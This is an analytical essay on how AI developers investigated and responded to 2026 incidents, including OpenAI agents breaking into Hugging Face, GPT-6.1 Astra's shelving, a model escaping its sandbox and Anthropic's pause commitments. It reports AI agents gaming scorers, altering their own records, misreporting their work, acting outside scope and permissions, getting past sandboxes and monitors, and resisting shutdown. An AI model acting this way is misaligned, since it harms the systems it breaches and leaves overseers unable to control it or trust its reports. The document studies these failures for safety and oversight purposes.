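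That answer holds only if models also respect such limits in untested settings. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, proposes a useful next test, which is to keep the clearer instruction, raise the pressure to finish, and see whether the resistance returns. For now, the result supports the faulty-task explanation for this one test, and the fix is one more sentence in the prompt. The developer still needs a way to stop the model that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

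### OpenAI's search for the cause

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could not carry out every step on the model that had done most of the damage. It told METR that the research model was unavailable even to its own researchers. Locking the model away was sensible, but it also prevented researchers from using it to reproduce what it had done. A quarantine plan should therefore name the people who may open the model, the experiments they may run and the isolated machines they must use.

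In the preliminary experiments described earlier, OpenAI found that attacks outside the assigned task could become more than a hundred times rarer when the model ran with a public product's instructions and software. This is evidence against the model having an aim that it pursues openly in every setting. But OpenAI names the product as ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another, and does not say which model it tested. The comparison changed the instructions and the software together, so it is unclear which mattered. A model that had only learned to behave well in products would give the same result.

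The evidence for faulty tasks is stronger. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were unsolved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

Impossible tasks may be only part of the reason agents joined the message board, because OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join. Agents rarely gave up, so those with the hardest tasks probably had more time to find the board. To separate the two causes, investigators could give every agent the same budget and vary only whether its task has a solution.

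It isn't clear how many tasks were impossible. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, can't be exploited in the intended way. If so, models have produced correct answers to at least 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution. Either the estimate is too high or some of the passes came from cheating.

A faulty task explains why an agent would look for another way to pass, but not why it would break into other systems. To explain the break-ins, OpenAI looked at training, using AI tools to review the reasoning from millions of past runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the attack, mostly in mild forms such as looking up answers on public websites. Some cases were more serious, including one in which an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. The agent got into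 the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full reward, so training made similar actions more likely.

This supports the habit reading, but the cheating rates come from training, where the mix of tasks may have changed over time. If later tasks were harder or more often broken, that could also have increased cheating. Testing saved checkpoints on a fixed set of tasks would show how much the model itself had changed.

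### What the agents were looking for

METR studied the motives more directly. It had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
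| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and believed that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to satisfy that scorer. METR understands that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. An agent that has learned to satisfy the checker would behave this way, and the break-in shows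 no sign of an aim to harm Hugging Face.

Some of the agents' behavior is harder to explain as the pursuit of a score. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs. However, several volunteers believed the scorer would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose. To find out whether agents put one another's success ahead of their own, investigators should look for volunteers who still had a good chance of passing.

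The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. METR found one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, but such objections rarely changed what an agent did. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. At least 20% showed interest in altering their own records. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and signs that they intended to deceive people were rare and weak.

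The explanation that best fits this evidence is that the models had a habit of getting a pass by any available route, which training had rewarded and impossible tasks triggered. The presence of other agents then made the habit far more damaging. OpenAI similarly blames impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages between agents.

METR had no time to check the classification of motives carefully, and found that the AI system doing the work often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading, which could make the motives look better than they were. All 100 agents joined after others had found a way to extract files from Hugging Face, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that began the search. The transcripts cover only agents that used the message board, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so they can't show what kept the others away.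 METR's agreement with OpenAI also ruled out studying how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse.

Investigators could narrow this down further by telling agents truthfully that the scorer looks only at the final answer. An agent seeking a pass should then submit its answer and stop, while one seeking wider access should carry on. Investigators could also offer full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If agents still attacked other systems, faulty tasks would no longer be enough to explain the attacks.

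### How far to trust an audit

AI tools now let auditors search far more material than people could read. For the review by METR and Redwood Research, AI agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The three investigators think they could not have done the work in the time they had without this help, but they also think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

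Such searches work best for behaviour that somebody has already described. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved in the attack. To find less familiar failures, Anthropic placed models from six developers in simulated situations in the summer of 2026 and looked for serious misalignment. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their findings can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. Tools for reading a model's internal activity might help identify motives, but in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues described earlier, they gave no advantage over reading the transcript.

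Auditors of a real model seldom find out whether they were right. A developer can measure their accuracy by building model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous tendency. Suppose one team trains 20 models and plants a hidden aim in 10 of them. A second team, which doesn't know which 10, examines them all with its usual tools. It detects the aim in 8 of the 10 and wrongly reports a hidden aim in 3 of the other 10.

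The same team now examines a real model that, based on other evidence, has a 10% chance of a hidden aim. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3% (0.02 divided by 0.65). If the team reports an aim, the chance rises to only about 23% (0.08 divided by 0.35), so the developer should look for independent evidence before accepting the report. Aims that researchers planted may also be easier to detect than those that training produced by accident. If so, the chance of a hidden aim after the team finds nothing would be higher than 3%.

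## Abandoning the project or continuing with limits

An investigation seldom ends in certainty. The developer may learn that a harmful goal is unlikely, or that it is more likely than anyone thought, but someone still has to decide what to do with a system whose goals are partly unknown.

### Six choices

People who argue about whether to "pull the plug" often mean different things by it. A developer has at least six choices:

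| Choice | What it involves | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon the model | Deleting the weights, or never running them again | A harmful aim is likely and investigators have little left to learn |
| Abandon the training method | Building no more systems with the same tasks, graders and rewards | The cause lies somewhere in training and nobody can isolate it |
| Roll back | Returning to an earlier version | The earlier version passes the tests that the later one failed |
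| Keep the model for study only | Running it on isolated machines for named researchers | The cause is unknown and the developer can guard the weights |
| Use it with limits | Giving it narrow tasks, few permissions and close monitoring | The worst failure within those limits would be tolerable |
| Use it fully | Giving it the access that the developer originally planned | Investigators found a harmless cause, and the repair held up in new settings |

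Deleting a model but keeping the method that produced it destroys evidence and leaves the probable cause of the problem in place. A rollback also leaves that cause in place unless the developer changes the method before the next training run.

The investigators' findings should narrow the options. Developers can usually fix a faulty task or a learned habit, but if nobody can trace a conflicting aim to a particular part of training, the whole method is in doubt.

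### A model of the decision

A small calculation shows what the decision depends on. It compares full use, limited use and abandonment, and assumes the following:

1. There is a 5% chance that the system has a harmful aim. Otherwise it is sound.
2. A harmful system that acts freely causes a loss of 1,000. Containment lets 5% of that loss through, which is 50.
3. Full use brings a benefit of 10 and limited use a benefit of 4, whether or not the system is harmful.
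4. Abandoning the system is worth 0. Money already spent doesn't count.
5. The developer cares only about the average result, and counts harm to other people as its own.

The unit could be a million dollars. All the figures are illustrative.

| Plan | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 | −40 |
| Limited use | 4 − 0.05 × 50 | +1.5 |
| Abandonment | | 0 |

Now suppose the developer can first run a test that costs 1. It catches 80% of harmful systems and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. The developer will use the system with limits if it passes and abandon it if it fails. The chance that the system is harmful and passes is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The chance that it is sound and passes is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. It therefore passes with a probability of 0.865, and the plan is worth

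0.865 × 4 − 0.01 × 50 − 1 = 1.96.

The best plan available is to continue with limited use if the system passes the test and to abandon the project if it fails. After a pass, the chance of a harmful aim is about 1.2%, which is still too high for full use. After a fail, the chance is about 30%, and even limited use would lose about 11 on average.

If containment lets 10% of the loss through, the value of limited use without the test falls to −1, so it is better to abandon an untested system. Testing first is still worth about +1.46. The test adds more value when containment is worse because it screens out most of the harmful systems before containment is needed.

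### Where the model can mislead

Nobody can measure the 5%. It comes from the judgement of people who have read the investigators' findings, and the best plan changes with it:

| Chance of a harmful aim | Best plan | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Test first, then full use after a pass and abandonment after a fail | +3.86 |
| 5% | Test first, then limited use after a pass and abandonment after a fail | +1.96 |
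| 10% | The same plan as at 5% | +1.32 |
| 30% | Abandonment without a test | 0 |

An executive who wants to launch can argue for 2% and a worried researcher for 30%, and the evidence may not prove either wrong. The calculation can't settle their dispute, but it identifies the number they disagree about. Each person involved could write down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. If the estimates range from 4% to 12%, they all lead to the same plan, so the group doesn't need to agree on one number.

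A less obvious weakness is that the model applies average figures to every harmful system. A more capable system is more likely to pass the test and more likely to get through the containment. Suppose harmful systems come in two kinds:

| | Clumsy | Capable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful systems | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of passing the test | 0% | 100% |
| Share of the loss that gets through containment | 1% | 21% |

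On average, the test still catches 80% of harmful systems and the containment still lets 5% of the loss through. Limited use without the test is still worth +1.5, but testing first is now worth only 0.865 × 4 − 0.01 × 210 − 1 = 0.36. This is because the test removes the clumsy systems, which the containment would have held anyway, and misses every capable one. A developer who trusted the averages would run the test and be worse off. Developers should therefore try out their tests and containment on the most capable systems they can safely build for the purpose.

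The model also adds gains and losses as though gains could always offset losses. This works for money up to a point, but a bankrupt company cannot earn its losses back, and no later benefit makes up for deaths. Suppose the 5% that gets through containment is really a 5% chance of the whole loss. Untested limited use then carries a 0.25% chance of disaster (0.05 × 0.05). A developer who takes the same risk with 20 unrelated systems has about a 5% chance of at least one disaster.

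For losses of this kind, the developer can set a ceiling on the chance of disaster and compare average values only among the plans that stay below it. A ceiling of 0.1% per system rules out untested limited use, whatever its average value. It allows the plan with the test, which has a 0.05% chance of disaster if the simple averages hold. With the two kinds of system above, that plan's chance would be 0.21%, so it would be ruled out too.

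Of these assumptions, a company is most likely to break the last, that the developer counts harm to others as its own. If the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, full use is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +5 to the company and limited use only +3.75, so it would see full use as the best plan even though it is the worst for everyone combined. This is a good reason to give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the product's revenue, and to involve an outsider when most of the possible harm would fall on outsiders.

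### Arguments for abandoning the system

One argument looks ahead to the developer's next system:

1. The system's training produced the dangerous behaviour.
2. The developer will reuse most of that training for its next system.
3. Nobody can identify the part of the training that was to blame.
4. The next system will therefore probably share the fault, and the developer should give up both the model and the method.

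The July attack gives some support to the first two premises. OpenAI believes that its agents' habit of improvising ways to communicate grew out of training with its official collaboration tool, where working with other agents helps. A developer would be reluctant to give up training that makes agents useful in teams. OpenAI also acknowledges that it is hard to ensure that agents can solve every task in the intended way in training runs as large as its own, so the next run will probably contain some of the same temptations.

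The third premise is easier to challenge. Baker and colleagues traced two widespread cheats to particular faults in the training tasks, and fixing those faults soon reduced the cheating. If investigators can do the same after an incident, the developer can fix the method and keep using it. If they can't, the argument holds, but it counts against the method more than against the one model in which the problem was found.

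A fault could also spread more directly if a system whose goals are in doubt helps to build its successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Two weeks is enough to run many automated tests, but METR expects a full investigation of one incident to take weeks or months.

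Another argument for abandonment is that the people making the decision will be too willing to continue. They have spent a great deal on the system, and people tend to let sunk costs influence them even though the money is gone whatever they choose. Suppose the system in the model cost 30 to build. Including that cost lowers full use to −70, limited use to −28.5 and abandonment to −30. The order doesn't change, but abandonment now looks like a loss of 30, and managers may take a bad risk to avoid it.

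Past spending can be a guide to future costs. If a replacement would cost as much as the original did, that is a reason to repair the existing system. After a public scandal, executives may instead be biased toward abandoning the system because they want to be seen deleting something. A fair test is to ask whether the company would use the system, given its present record, if it had just received it for free. Somebody who did not approve the original spending should answer.

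The third argument comes from safety engineering, and rests on how little testing can prove:

1. A system that could do severe harm needs good evidence that such failures will be extremely rare.
2. Testing alone can't provide that evidence, because it would take far too many tests.
3. Engineers normally make up the difference by understanding the design, and nobody understands the design of a large AI model well enough.
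4. Nobody can therefore justify relying on the model where a failure would be severe.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the numbers behind the second premise. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Regulators expect a commercial aircraft to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flying hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

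Aircraft engineers avoid this by examining the design first. If they are 95% confident that it contains no faults, they can expect about 10*n* more hours without failure after the first *n*. They also don't need evidence for the aircraft's whole lifetime on the first day. If the few aircraft flying in the first year will need 100,000 safe hours, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, and the first year's flights then provide evidence for the second. The tenfold gain depends on understanding the design, so a developer who can't explain how a model works can't assume it.

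One advantage AI developers have over aircraft makers is that they can copy a model cheaply. By running 100,000 copies at once, they could complete a billion hours of testing in about 14 months. But the tests also have to match the conditions of real use, the grader has to recognise every failure, and the future has to resemble the past. If a model can tell a test from real work, the tests no longer match those conditions. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

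Testing components separately can also miss failures that arise from how they interact. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many serious accidents happen when parts that each work as intended interact in unexpected ways. Even a billion hours of testing agents one at a time would not have shown how 1,200 of them would use a message board.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose guarding AI with simpler systems rather than abandoning it. For example, if an AI agent prepares payments, a short conventional program could reject any payment above $500 or to an unapproved account. Engineers can examine that program thoroughly, and its limits hold whatever the agent's goals are. Engineers have used this approach for years with bought-in software that they could not fully inspect.

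This answers the argument well for narrow tasks with limits that a simple program can check. It works less well for an agent that writes emails or repairs customers' servers, because no short program can recognise every harmful email or command. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards will need AI to perceive what is going on, which brings back some of the original problem.

### Arguments for continuing

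The simplest argument for continuing is that researchers need the system in order to study it. That is a good reason to keep the weights in quarantine and run copies on isolated machines, but not to put the system into a product. A defender of limited use might reply that some behaviour appears only in real work. But a developer that releases the system for that reason is using its customers as test subjects, and should at least tell them.

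The argument from competition is more influential, and Anthropic has set it out most fully:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If a careful developer stops, less careful ones will continue.
3. The careful developer will then lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and its influence over the industry.
4. Its stopping could therefore leave the world less safe.

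In the decision model, this argument changes the value of abandonment. If customers would switch to a rival's system that does an extra 3 units of harm on average, abandonment is worth −3. Limited use with the weaker containment, at −1, is then the better choice. This result depends on the estimate of 3, for which a company will seldom have good evidence.

Most developers probably think they are more careful than their rivals, so they can all use the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. The argument also justifies much less than people often claim. It gives a careful company a reason to stay in business, which it can usually do without one particular model. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it had added two other models to the same family the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release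 over safety standards*.

The second premise may also be open to change. OpenAI has written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Florida's attorney general accepted that assessment and asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A rule that binds every developer would greatly weaken the argument, but a state court can bind only some of them and has no power over developers in China.

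People who want to continue also argue that no large model is fully understood, and that it would be inconsistent to reject this one for that reason when companies and governments use such models every day. This argument is sound against anyone who demands complete understanding, but an alarming act is additional evidence about one system. If investigators thought a given model of this type had a 1% chance of having a harmful aim, and now put the chance at 10% for this one, they have a reason to treat it differently. Consistency could also justify tighter limits on every model instead of looser limits on this one.

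Aviation offers a better version of this argument. Airlines keep flying a type of aircraft after minor failures because they report and investigate each one and the regulator orders repairs. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if it keeps flying and the repairs are imperfect. But aircraft designers must ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so most faults show up first in smaller failures. To learn the same way, an AI developer needs containment strong enough to keep the first failures small. If the containment is too weak for that, aviation also has a precedent for stopping, since regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

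### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave up little when it deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the July attack, because it had never planned to sell that model. GPT-6.1 Astra was harder to give up because OpenAI had intended to launch it in October inside ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Its annual developer conference, where it usually presents new products, was the next day.

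Most of the details come from The Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs with less help, and was less prone to "model laziness" (stopping before the work was done), according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. However, it was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also carried on with tasks when it should have asked the user, and used outside tools and services even when this could be unsafe.

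Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The improvement and the fault may have the same cause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while having it push through obstacles. An agent that treats a missing permission as another obstacle will finish more tasks. OpenAI had seen the same persistence in the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

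OpenAI kept some of what it had built. It reportedly plans to use the same base model, meaning the model before the later stages of training that turn it into a product, for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI will also look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Of the six choices, this is closest to a rollback, because customers still have GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI returns to an earlier point in the new model's training.

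The decision looks sensible. The benefit of using a doubtful system is only what it adds to the next best one, and OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra. A modest improvement was a poor reason to accept an agent that gives false accounts of its work, since users rely on those accounts to notice everything else that goes wrong.

Keeping the base model makes sense if the fault came from later training. OpenAI was assuming that it did, because it announced that it would keep the base before it had found the cause. Its plan after the July attack also included adding more material about safe behaviour to the earliest stage of training, which suggests that it doesn't think such faults can be repaired only through reinforcement learning. If a new model trained from the same base soon showed the same deception, the base might be the cause.

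The planned repair is also risky, because if graders reward reports that merely sound honest, the model may learn to write convincing false ones. OpenAI can reduce this risk by comparing the model's reports with tool records that the model cannot change.

OpenAI said this decision was separate from its halt to frontier training that month. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A lower bar for internal use would be hard to defend, because the worst of OpenAI's known incidents in 2026 happened during its own training and testing. The press accounts do not establish whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, or include the test scores that would show how far it fell short.

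### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

OpenAI made its decision about one model at the time, whereas Anthropic had tried to commit itself years ahead. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. If its models advanced faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

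Anthropic dropped this commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. That version turned some of the more demanding future safeguards, including strong protection of model weights against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower any safeguard already in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies end. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on safety and were prioritizing growth and competition. The third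 was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and probably out of reach without help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. It now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

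In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. He also asks why another company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post supporting the change, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to his mast. The post, written in a personal capacity, had already argued that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

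Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic kept the right to change its policy and some of its staff apparently described the policy as firmer than that. For contingency planning, the effect on the decision to stop matters more than who was misled. If a company may withdraw its promise to stop once keeping that promise becomes expensive, it has not settled the decision in advance.

Anthropic's reasons also differ in strength. The ambiguity of the tests is a weak reason to drop a pause, because the company already handled it by adopting the safeguards whenever it could not rule out the danger. Its complaint was that uncertain results did not persuade anyone else. The impossibility of the strongest safeguards is a better reason, because a pledge that no company can meet leads to either an indefinite pause or a broken promise. But critics can fairly answer that the pledge was meant to produce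 an indefinite pause if the danger is real and nobody can guard against it.

The argument from competition remains. Anthropic feared that a careful developer would pause while others went on without strong safeguards, but it conceded in its July version that this situation had "not yet arisen". The February version had already introduced commitments that depend on competitors. Under the July wording, Anthropic will delay its work if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

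These commitments leave out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. In that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, a clarification it added in April. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* cites Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work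 and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He wants a law that would let regulators block training or internal use when the risk is unacceptable, so that a careful company would not have to stop alone.

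The delay weakens the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. Amodei described the delays as costly, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is a much smaller step than abandoning a model. The delay also shows that a company can pause without a binding promise. Anthropic alone will judge in January whether it has made enough progress, and its shareholders are now watching the cost.

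## Resuming work with partial understanding

A developer that resumes work has to decide how much to restart and how soon. It still can't predict what the system will pursue in untested settings, so it should widen the system's access only as fast as it gathers evidence about the system's behaviour.

### Staging the restart

When OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July 2026, it launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of them could exploit the next gap in the containment. A staged restart begins with the smallest workload that tests the repair or completes work the company urgently needs. A workload can also be too small or too easy to show whether the repair worked. If an agent misbehaved only on impossible tasks, a week of easy tasks without misbehavior is little evidence of that.

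The limits should be tighter than they were before the incident, even if investigators think they have found the cause, because they may be wrong. One named person should approve each step and sign a note on the evidence. If a committee approves a step and nobody signs, each member can assume somebody else read the logs. Before the first run, staff should also write down what would stop the work again. After weeks of delay, staff want the restart to succeed, and a minor breach starts to look like something they can fix along the way.

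Here is a specimen for a coding agent that broke into a neighbouring server while repairing software:

| Stage | Workload | Limits | Who approves the stage | What stops it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 old tasks, including those in which the agent broke in | No network; a person watches every run | Safety lead | Any attempt to act outside the task |
| 2 | 3,000 new tasks, chosen by people who did not make the repair | No network; a monitor can stop any run | Safety lead | Any such attempt, or a failed shutdown drill |
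| 3 | One team's real work, 100 runs a day for a month | A short list of permitted destinations | Security lead | One attempt that succeeds, or two blocked attempts in a week |
| 4 | The original workload, in growing batches | The limits of stage 3, until a separate decision loosens them | Chief executive | The same as at stage 3 |

A stop at any stage sends the work back to stage 1, because the explanation behind the repair was probably incomplete.

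OpenAI followed part of this pattern in August. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, so size was apparently not its only criterion. The paper does not explain why OpenAI held these runs back longer, but one possible reason is that experiments use newer methods, whose effects are harder to predict.

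For Astra, OpenAI also added an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before more employees could use it. By November, there was a safety review between each stage of development and the next. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. This wording leaves it unclear which decisions reach either group, and the company does not name the person who approves an ordinary step.

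### Repairing one fault or the whole class

Investigators usually find one fault, such as a particular opening in a network. That fault belongs to a class that includes every opening that would let an agent do the same thing. Staff can show that they have closed the opening they found by trying it again, but to show that they have eliminated the whole class, they would have to rule out openings that nobody has discovered.

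OpenAI's first publicised restart of the summer illustrates the difference. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, whereas this one kept looking for a way past it. In one internal test, the model was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent about an hour getting past the sandbox's restrictions and submitted its results publicly. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it.

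OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and similar incidents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the repairs. Staff turned the observed failures into new tests. They found that their models retained instructions less well during long runs, and trained the model to retain them better. They also added the monitor that reviews a whole session, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

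Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command to end every process that the model had permission to end on a machine. Only a timeout kept it from doing damage. Staff should grade such an action by what it would have done if it had worked, because a similar command could succeed next time.

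A replay also may not reproduce the misbehavior. OpenAI acknowledges that models' actions are partly random and that staff can't recreate the original conditions perfectly. If a replay raises no alarm, the repair may have worked, or the model may have just acted differently this time.

Showing the monitor a recording of the original actions avoids that problem. OpenAI did this when it retrospectively tested its monitors on the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. An agent that used a different route, or wrote less openly about its plans, might still get past the monitors.

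The repair also has to cover every place where the fault could occur. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the day it learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had restored one model with close monitoring while other models ran hacking evaluations without it. In August OpenAI addressed this gap in monitoring by extending it to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

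Staff can estimate how many flaws of a given class remain undiscovered by having two teams search for them separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If only three flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100 (20 × 15 / 3), and about 68 would remain.

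The overlap between the flaws that two teams find separately can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. This estimate is more informative than a falling number of discoveries, which OpenAI reported for the testing agents that attacked its training environment. The number of discoveries may fall because few flaws remain or because the searchers have run out of ideas. But the estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws. Two teams of agents running on the same model probably would, so one team should use different tools or consist of people.

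### Five pauses compared

| What stopped | Cause | Length | Conditions for restarting | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of the long-running model | Misbehaviour | Not published; access returned several weeks before 20 July | New tests, further training, monitoring of whole sessions | OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention by 20 July |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning of models meant for release | Misbehaviour, and signs that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more evidence of alignment | An agent in a training run got online on 20 September |
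| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Misbehaviour | 11 days, until 1 October | No live internet, attacks by testing agents, a better shutdown system | Training was still offline on 18 November |
| Anthropic: some hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Misbehaviour during wrongly configured tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic: training of a new base model | Risk that somebody would steal the weights | More than a month | Better protection of weights and intellectual property | In November it put back the start of its next frontier model to January |

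OpenAI has described the cause of its August pause in more than one way. In its posts, it names both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability, but according to Fortune, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both accounts can be true, since the company may already have planned safeguards that the attack made urgent. The cause still matters because it determines what a developer has to show before resuming work. After a break-in, the developer has to show that it has dealt with that kind of break-in. A more capable model requires stronger safeguards for as long as the company uses it, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

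The August restart had a mixed result. An agent in a training run was online again 23 days after the largest run resumed, so OpenAI had not eliminated this class of fault. Its new monitoring detected the agent's access quickly, a great improvement on July, but the automatic stop failed.

After the September escape, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, according to Diario TI. The company therefore does not have to prove that this model has stopped behaving that way. Other models that OpenAI trained in similar ways may behave the same way, and the decision does little to address that risk. The company restarted its other frontier training on 1 October but did not explain the new conditions until 23 October, so outsiders could not object to them before the restart.

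Anthropic's last two pauses are easy to confuse because its October share filing disclosed both, and NDTV's report mentions the halted base model and the agents that reached outside systems in the same sentence. Anthropic paused evaluations and training environments because its models had done things they should not have. It delayed further training of the base model because people might steal the model.

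The evidence needed to end a pause depends on why the pause began. After misbehaviour, the developer needs evidence about the model's conduct and containment. After a security review, it needs evidence that intruders and dishonest employees can't copy the weights. One kind of evidence can't replace the other, because a well-behaved model is still worth stealing, and securing a model against theft doesn't prevent it from attacking another company during a test. The two concerns overlap only if a model might copy out its own weights, in which case the developer has to satisfy both sets of conditions. It is unclear whether the base model in the October filing is the one whose training Anthropic postponed in November.

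### How much a clean test proves

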